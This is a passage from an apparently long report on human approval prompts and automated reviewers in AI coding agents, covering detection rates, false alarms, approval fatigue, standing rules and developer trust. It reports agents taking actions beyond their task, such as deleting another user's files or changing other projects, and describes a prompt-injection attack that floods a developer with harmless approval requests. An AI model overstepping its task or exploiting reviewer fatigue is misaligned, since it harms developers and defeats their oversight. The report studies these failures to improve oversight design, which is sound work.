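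If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer alone. For commands like these, asking the developer to confirm everything the reviewer allows would add many interruptions and very little protection.

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change. The decline is consistent with habituation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Perhaps more importantly, testers missed about 83 percent even near the start. Fatigue within the session can't explain those misses, so showing fewer prompts might not make people attentive. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts, and others may not have recognised the danger or cared about it.

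There is good reason to doubt that the 13.6 percent catch rate applies to developers in general. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it to justify making automated review the default. The testers were paid to take part, and a bad command could not harm their own projects. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite an earlier banking experiment in which two thirds of people playing a role ignored every sign of danger, compared with a third of those using their own passwords. If having something to lose halved the misses here too, people would catch about 57 percent of the dangerous commands, still well below 89 percent.

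The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easy for the reviewer to catch. A developer has an advantage when the danger depends on unwritten facts, such as whether a colleague still needs a branch. Because every planted command was dangerous, the comparison doesn't measure how many harmless actions each would block.

Other evidence supports this, though it also has weaknesses. Anthropic used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Salerno and colleagues describe an independent experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They had explicitly approved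 most of the actions that overstepped.

The exact detection rate is uncertain, but a design shouldn't depend on developers catching nearly every bad request. The comparison for the import used q = 0.136, from the tester study, as its pessimistic case. A team with attentive developers could use a higher figure, preferably one it has measured.

### Why most denials could be false alarms

Automated review replaces most prompts with occasional denials, but a developer can also become habituated to those, especially if they are often wrong. How often they are wrong depends heavily on how many dangerous actions the agent attempts. The table extends the earlier estimate for 10,000 actions, based on the error rates that Anthropic reported in March, to an agent that attempts ten times as many dangerous ones:

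| | 10 dangerous actions | 100 dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct denials | 8 | 83 |
| False alarms | 40 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 2 | 17 |
| Share of denials that are correct | 17% | 68% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the actions are harmless in both cases. In general, if r is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of denials that are correct is

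r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f]

With these error rates, half of the denials are correct when about 48 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. Nobody has published the actual rate of dangerous actions in ordinary coding work.

A denial message should therefore name the blocked action and the rule that applied, without accusing the agent, let alone the developer, of doing something dangerous. "The automated reviewer blocked the live test under the rule 'Production Write'" is true whether or not the test was safe. "Dangerous database command prevented" could be wrong five times out of six, and a developer who checks a few such messages and finds that the commands were safe will learn to ignore them.

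The message shouldn't call the denial a probable mistake either. In the first column, a randomly chosen action has a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous, while a denied one has a 17 percent chance. That is far too low to justify an accusation, but high enough that the developer should check the action before approving it. The most useful addition is the fact that would show if the action is dangerous, such as whether the command writes to the live database or a copy.

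False alarms also tend to come in groups. For example, the reviewer may block a company's storage bucket six times because nobody has listed it as trusted. Telling the developer about all six blocks at once, and asking whether the company owns the bucket, is more useful than sending six warnings.

### Asking less often

Widening the safe zone is the most direct way to reduce prompts, and Codex's sandbox already handles most actions without one. Fatigue doesn't affect a sandbox as it does a developer reviewing prompts, but a sandbox takes work to maintain. Anthropic points out that someone has to configure each new capability, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox may also make developers too relaxed about the prompts that remain. Some of the people interviewed by Salerno and colleagues pay less attention to requests when the agent is sandboxed, even though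 requests to leave the sandbox need the most attention.

Automated review can remove many of the remaining prompts. Before Kiro had automated review, it prompted users on roughly 1,580 of every 10,000 tool calls. In a later sample with automated review, it prompted them on about 60 of every 10,000 actions. The drop is large, but the comparison is rough because the samples came from different groups of users.

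The reviewer's 89 percent in the tester study may not hold for ambiguous requests. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the reviewers in three widely used coding agents on actions the user had not authorised, and the reviewers wrongly approved 54 to 93 percent of these actions. In one example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it could remove. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the reviewer approved. A tired developer might also have approved this, but an attentive one could have noticed the other user's name. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

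Asking less can even catch more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and finds, in a model and not a study of people, that asking about more actions can make the system less safe. The tester figures allow a simple version of the argument. Suppose that developers catch 17 percent of dangerous actions in their first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that:

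- If the agent asks about 100 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly, the developer catches 11 percent of them.
- If it asks only about the 40 riskiest actions, and these include 90 percent of the dangerous ones, the developer catches 15.3 percent.

If the number of prompts caused the fall in detection, the shorter list is better as long as it includes at least 65 percent of the dangerous actions. Both results are still poor, so the agent should replace the most damaging actions with reversible ones, or leave them out, instead of relying on the prompt.

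A limit on prompts could also help against deliberate attacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. For example, instructions hidden in a file might make an agent request approval for fifty harmless actions before the one the attacker wants. Rules that count denials wouldn't detect this, because the developer would have approved all fifty.

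### Making a prompt harder to ignore

Some prompts are unavoidable, but designers can partly counteract habituation, for example by varying the prompts' appearance. Vance and colleagues used warnings that changed by adding a symbol, turning the background red, jiggling or zooming in. In the field experiment, compliance with the varied warnings fell more slowly than compliance with unchanging ones and was still high after three weeks.

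If a coding tool varies the look of every prompt at random, a red background can no longer mark an action as irreversible. The tool could instead keep routine prompts plain and give the rare serious ones a distinct look. This would also help stop habituation to routine prompts from spreading to serious ones, though the experiments tested variation over time, not this arrangement.

Another approach makes the user wait or do something before approving. In the five-minute dialog experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, some designs highlighted the text and delayed the button, while others made people move the mouse across the text or retype it. Between 44 and 74 percent of people noticed the new instruction immediately with these designs, compared with 14 percent with the ordinary dialog. Retyping worked best. In their follow-up, heavy exposure weakened some designs, but not the two that forced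 people to interact with the text.

Retyping also put people off harmless actions. In another experiment, an online game asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer. With an ordinary dialog, 41 of 81 people granted access to every file, compared with 2 of 28 when people had to retype the permission. But approval of the harmless cookie also fell, from 47 of 82 people to 7 of 30. Similarly, extending a delay from five to ten seconds reduced approval of the harmless request as much as approval of the dangerous one.

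An extra "Are you sure?" probably won't make people reconsider. Firefox's connection warning took three clicks to dismiss, and Akhawe and Felt found that 84 percent of people who made the first two clicks also made the third. They suggest that people decide once and then click through the remaining steps.

A coding tool should therefore require developers to type a confirmation only before rare, irreversible actions, and the confirmation should make them check the fact most likely to change their decision. Before the agent deletes the `full_name` column in the database migration, for example, the tool could ask the developer to retype the name of the database. This would help if the agent had connected to the live database by mistake. Retyping the column's name would help less, since the developer already expects the agent to delete that column.

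### Asking about a plan

A plan combines many small decisions into one larger one. For the migration, the developer could approve the six steps once and decide separately whether to delete the old column. The developer would then read one page at the start, with the whole task in mind, instead of forty commands without context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists plan review among the forms of oversight that go beyond approving or rejecting single actions.

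The 39 percent rejection rate makes this promising, but it doesn't show that people catch dangerous steps in plans. Nobody has published a version of the tester study with a dangerous step hidden in a plan. Plans might also lose their effect if agents presented them as often as they now present commands.

A plan also can't cover what the agent hasn't foreseen. A developer who approved "find the fault, repair the script, run the tests" for the import did not approve the use of the administrator credential that the agent found later. The agent should ask again before doing anything outside the plan. A written plan, like the recorded scope of autonomy in OpenAI's Model Spec, gives the harness or a reviewer something to check the agent's actions against.

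### Google's limit on false alarms

Static analysis has a similar problem, and Google handles it with a numerical limit. A check may appear during code review only if fewer than 10 percent of its warnings are "effective false positives", meaning warnings that developers choose not to act on, even if they are technically correct (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*). Developers can mark a warning as not useful, and the team can repair or switch off a check that gets too many complaints.

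If this limit applied to every denial, Claude Code's reviewer would be far outside it. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, about 83 percent of its denials would be false alarms. To lower that to 10 percent without missing more dangerous actions, Anthropic would have to cut the percentage of safe actions the reviewer denies from 0.4 percent to about 0.01 percent.

The limit makes more sense for messages that need a response from the developer. If developers find more than one in ten of those messages pointless, the team should look at which rules produce them. The reviewer can stay strict while the developer sees only the few denials that affect the result or need a decision.

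A ten percent limit on false alarms is still too strict for some actions. A missed warning at Google may leave a bug that someone can fix later, but a wrongly approved deletion may be permanent. Accepting several false alarms to prevent one such loss would be reasonable, as long as these messages stay rare. A team should also be careful about counting every override as a false alarm, since a tired developer may override a correct denial. Asking developers "Was this block a mistake?" after the task, for a small sample of blocks, would give better data than counting overrides.

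### Checking whether people still read

A team can measure attention to prompts directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. For a coding tool, this could be a prompt with a dangerous command that the harness will never run. If each of ten developers received one a week, the team would have about 40 results a month, enough to distinguish a detection rate near 14 percent from one near 50 percent.

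Developers should know that the tests exist, and managers shouldn't use the results to punish individuals, since missing a prompt through habituation isn't carelessness. Knowing about the tests may make people more attentive, which is useful but means the rate could fall if the tests stopped. Tests should also be rare, because each one adds an interruption.

Yu and colleagues propose simpler measures for code review: rotating reviewers, and having a second person check after someone approves many changes in a row. A long run of approvals is weak evidence of careless review, because all the changes may have been good, but it is a sensible way to choose what to recheck. If developers miss most of the planted commands, the team should block those actions by default, or send them to a colleague who hasn't spent the day approving the agent's requests, rather than add another prompt.

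## How developers override, set rules and adjust their trust

An agent that blocks more actions by default will also block some the developer needs. The developer can then approve that action once, run it by hand, or write a rule that covers similar cases in future. These options differ in how much they allow and for how long, and developers often allow far more than the current task requires.

### Approving one blocked action

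Codex has a narrow override for its automated reviewer's denials. As OpenAI described it in May 2026, the developer types `/approve` in the terminal and picks one of up to ten recent denials from the conversation. The approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context. The reviewer also checks the retry, taking the developer's approval into account, but it can still deny the action if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

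Suppose the developer uses this override for the blocked live test of the import, and the retry fails because the file path was wrong. The corrected command is a different action, so the approval doesn't cover it. Approving again is a minor inconvenience for a single test, but it would be tiresome for an action the agent needs all day, such as uploading to a company storage bucket. A rule makes more sense for that kind of action.

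Claude Code's hard denials, such as the one for data exfiltration, have no such override. Organisations can add their own hard rules, which apply even if one of their users asks for the action.

Leaving auto mode gets past a hard denial, but according to Anthropic, it also immediately restores the broad allow rules that auto mode suspends. A developer who switches modes for one blocked file may unintentionally let every later Python script run without a reviewer or a prompt. Running the one command in a separate terminal avoids this.

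Some developers leave auto mode because they want more control. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at Gusto who checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production systems. This is sensible, but Claude Code won't ask before running commands that an allow rule covers, so anyone who does the same should review their allow rules first.

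### Standing rules

A standing allow rule lets the agent run every matching command without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules are close to unlimited. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent allowed any command that starts with an interpreter such as Python or Node. It doesn't say whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one, or only of users with a rule, in which case just under half had. At some point, 62 percent of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

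A developer who has just approved five harmless Python scripts may add a rule that allows `python` so that the prompts stop. The rule covers every Python script the agent may ever write, not only the five the developer has judged, so its risk should be judged by the worst command it could match.

OpenAI recommends precise rules, such as one for `cargo test` or `pnpm run lint`, and warns against rules for `python` or `curl`. But even a precise rule can cover more than it seems to. `pnpm run lint` runs whatever the project's settings define as "lint", so an agent that can edit those settings can change what the command does.

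Developers can often avoid adding an allow rule. If Codex keeps requesting approval to write to the same scratch folder, OpenAI advises adding that folder to the sandbox's writable area. Codex keeps transcripts of past sessions by default, so a developer can ask it to find the most common approval requests before changing any settings.

Standing rules can forbid actions too. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, including recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both are good uses of a deny rule, because a mistake could do real harm and a person can easily handle the occasional legitimate deletion or message by hand.

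### An experiment with rules written in advance

People who write rules before the work starts have time to think, so their rules might protect them better than approvals given under time pressure. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 people in the United States, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Yan excluded people who work in the software industry, so the results apply to developers only indirectly.

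The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven overreached, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. One group decided on every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight of the required actions and left the person to decide on the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

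| | Approve each action | Automated review | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

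The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were prompted about. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. If people who set rules had approved prompts at the same 40.3 percent rate as people who saw every action, they would have blocked about 61 percent of the overreach, slightly more than the other group did. The extra approvals therefore account for the whole gap between the groups. Yan's data don't show why people who set rules approved more, though these people may have felt that the rules were already protecting them.

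The 16 "never" rules that people wrote blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 actions that the tasks required. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach and nothing else, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to a question about an overreach action before the task was later prompted to approve that action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

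The experiment doesn't show that written rules are worse than the reviewers in Claude Code or Codex. Those reviewers deny actions, whereas Yan's automated review left every doubtful action to the person. The categories were very broad, nothing real was at stake, and some of the overreach was mild. For instance, everyone in the rules group who was asked about it let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

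All three groups reported feeling a high level of control, so a developer's sense of control is poor evidence that a set of rules works. Yan suggests showing people which actions an "ask" rule would send to them for approval, which a coding tool could do from its logs. Someone who chooses "ask" for database writes might see that the rule would have produced 30 prompts last week, and decide to allow writes to the test database and forbid the rest.

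### Learning when a developer wants to be asked

Software could also work out a developer's preferences from past decisions. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present a coding agent that does this. They first surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

Hedwig has hard constraints, which the software enforces, and softer guidance, which it adds to the model's instructions when relevant. For actions that no hard constraint settles, it calculates a score between 0 and 1:

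score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

The thirteen x values describe the proposed action, such as the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar ones. Each weight w sets how much one of these values counts, and b is a constant. In the published demonstration, an action that scored above 0.90 ran silently. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it ran and appeared in a summary. Below 0.20, Hedwig asked the developer first.

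After each decision, Hedwig adjusts the weights by stochastic gradient descent. In its standard form, this method changes each weight by

η(y − score)xᵢ

where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, and η is a small number that controls the speed of learning. If an action scored 0.6 and the developer denies it, y − score is −0.6, so similar actions will score lower next time. In this way, five approvals of changes to a utility file make Hedwig ask less about that file, and three denials on an interface file make it ask more.

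The demonstration's thresholds are quite permissive. This kind of model is meant to estimate the chance of approval, so an action with a score of 0.25 would run even though the developer would probably have said no. That may be acceptable for a small code edit, which the developer can revert after reading the summary. But Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether an action is reversible, and irreversibility should be one of the main reasons to ask the developer first.

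A more basic problem is that approval can mean several things. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that a tool shouldn't assume from them alone that the developer wants the same decision in future. One interviewee, with three hours left to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and just test the result. In the update above, y is 1 whether or not the developer read the request. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes, but Shukla and colleagues don't explain whether a careless approval counts for less.

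Hedwig also infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins once they have approved at least 90 percent of actions. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, so many would reach this threshold, including people with approval fatigue. Fewer prompts might still be right for them, but an agent that learned from approvals given without judgement could stop asking about actions it should check with them.

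A safer design would use the pattern of approvals to suggest a narrow rule and let the developer decide whether to adopt it. Yan proposes that after repeated approvals of messages to one recipient, the tool could offer to allow that recipient and keep asking about new ones. A coding tool could similarly offer to stop asking about `npm test` in one project after a dozen approvals. Hedwig also lets developers reduce trust that has gone too far. After a bad change to a programming interface, for example, the developer can withdraw trust for interface changes alone and keep everything else Hedwig has learned.

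Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig only on simulated developers, in one run of two small tasks with 11 file changes. A language model judged that a cautious developer would want to approve four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the cautious developer's preferences in its `CLAUDE.md` file, asked about two. It didn't ask about two changes to function signatures, although the file told it to ask before making them. For a permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did.

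This is too little evidence to say that Hedwig would suit real developers. The skipped questions do show that a model can overlook a written preference, so limits that matter should go in a permission rule that the software enforces.

### What a yes or a no covers

Salerno and colleagues' study gives some idea of which limits those are. The interviews took place between June and August 2026, and the survey was then used to check whether a wider group recognised the same patterns. Respondents came mainly through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented.

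Almost all (98.1 percent) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. By contrast, 61.7 percent said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1 percent would never grant administrator rights. While 69.2 percent were less willing to allow deletion, only 23.4 percent would never allow it. A developer who shares these views has good reason to write deny rules for sensitive data and administrator rights, and to decide on deletions case by case. Yan's participants often approved things they had said they would never allow, which is a reason to write the deny rules before any request arrives.

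An approval can permit more than the developer intended. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed other projects too. Those changes were within its permissions but outside the task. An approval limited to one folder for one task would have prevented them. Among respondents, 56.1 percent wanted finer control over permissions or resources.

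A no can cover too little if the developer meant to reject a whole approach, a difference that Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to recognise. If the agent repairing the import asks to log in with the administrator's credential, the prompt could offer two ways to say no:

- "Don't run this command" leaves the agent free to propose another way to connect.
- "Don't use administrator access for this task" also rules out other administrator accounts and scripts that log in indirectly.

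The software would have to store the second answer as a limit on the effect, because a rule that matches the text of one command would miss a script that does the same thing. It should also pass the limit to subagents and the automated reviewer. Until tools offer such a choice, the developer can state the broader limit in the conversation, which the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex both read.

### Trust that fits the tool

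Trust partly determines how closely developers check an agent and how readily they override its reviewer. Lee and See (2004) write in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides people's reliance on automation when it is too complex to understand completely. They distinguish misuse, relying on automation inappropriately, from disuse, rejecting its capabilities. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that people avoid both misuse and disuse.

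Approving a command without reading it because the last fifty were harmless is misuse. Turning off a reviewer after three false alarms is disuse if the reviewer has also been stopping real damage. Calibrated trust also varies by task. A developer can reasonably trust an agent to write tests but not to decide which credentials it may use.

The reviewer's false alarms and misses affect trust differently. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) reports an experiment in which students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system faults. The paper distinguishes compliance (responding when the alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't). An aid prone to false alarms harmed overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to weaken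 only reliance.

For a coding agent, compliance means respecting a denial, and reliance means leaving an allowed action unchecked. If developers react as the students did, they will override correct denials and doubt approvals from a reviewer that raises many false alarms. This supports Anthropic's decision to add a second, slower stage to its reviewer. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, then at the error rates Anthropic reported in March, the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. If each false alarm takes a minute to handle, the second stage is worthwhile unless the damage from that one action takes more than about 13 hours to repair.

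Some missed actions would do far more damage than a false alarm, so the error that harms trust most isn't always the one to minimise. Developers notice false alarms immediately but may not discover a miss for weeks, if ever, so their trust can stay high while misses accumulate.

Explaining why an automated aid makes mistakes can restore people's trust in it, sometimes more than it deserves. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) describes experiments in which students searched pictures of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. But the explanation increased their trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve it.

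An explanation of a false alarm should therefore help the developer predict the next one. "The reviewer doesn't know which storage buckets your company owns" does this, because it gives the developer a reason to doubt blocks on uploads to the company's own buckets but not to a stranger's server. "Automated reviewers sometimes make mistakes" doesn't help, because it could explain any error. One of the Gusto engineers told Vorwerck that when the reviewer stopped him, "it made sense and explained why". He is only one customer, and Anthropic chose to feature him, but his comment fits the finding that people tolerate an interruption better when they know the reason.

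### How experience changes oversight

Experienced users give agents more freedom and also interrupt them more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. People with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 percent.

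In Anthropic's interpretation, people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That would be a sensible change, since frequent prompts catch so little. But someone who has turned off prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions would rise even if people watched no more closely than before. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption therefore doesn't always mean that someone caught a dangerous action.

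Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people gradually finding the setting they wanted. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the tool before reaching 750 sessions, leaving the more trusting ones in the data.

In surveys, developers describe their trust as conditional. For Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people answered a question about how far they trust the output of AI tools in their work:

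| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four positive answers and reports that 87 percent have some trust in AI output, compared with 31 percent a year earlier. Much of this increase may come from a change in the question. In 2025, developers rated how much they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46 percent distrusted it and 33 percent trusted it. A developer who trusts only what they can check could easily have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and a positive answer in 2026.

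Developers' choice of tasks also suggests caution, since they mostly use AI where they can judge the result and a mistake does limited harm. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67 percent of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, but only 20 percent use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems.

These questions were about AI output in general and did not cover trust in an agent's account of an action it declined. If the same condition applies there, about half of developers will believe such an account only when they can easily check it against the harness's record.
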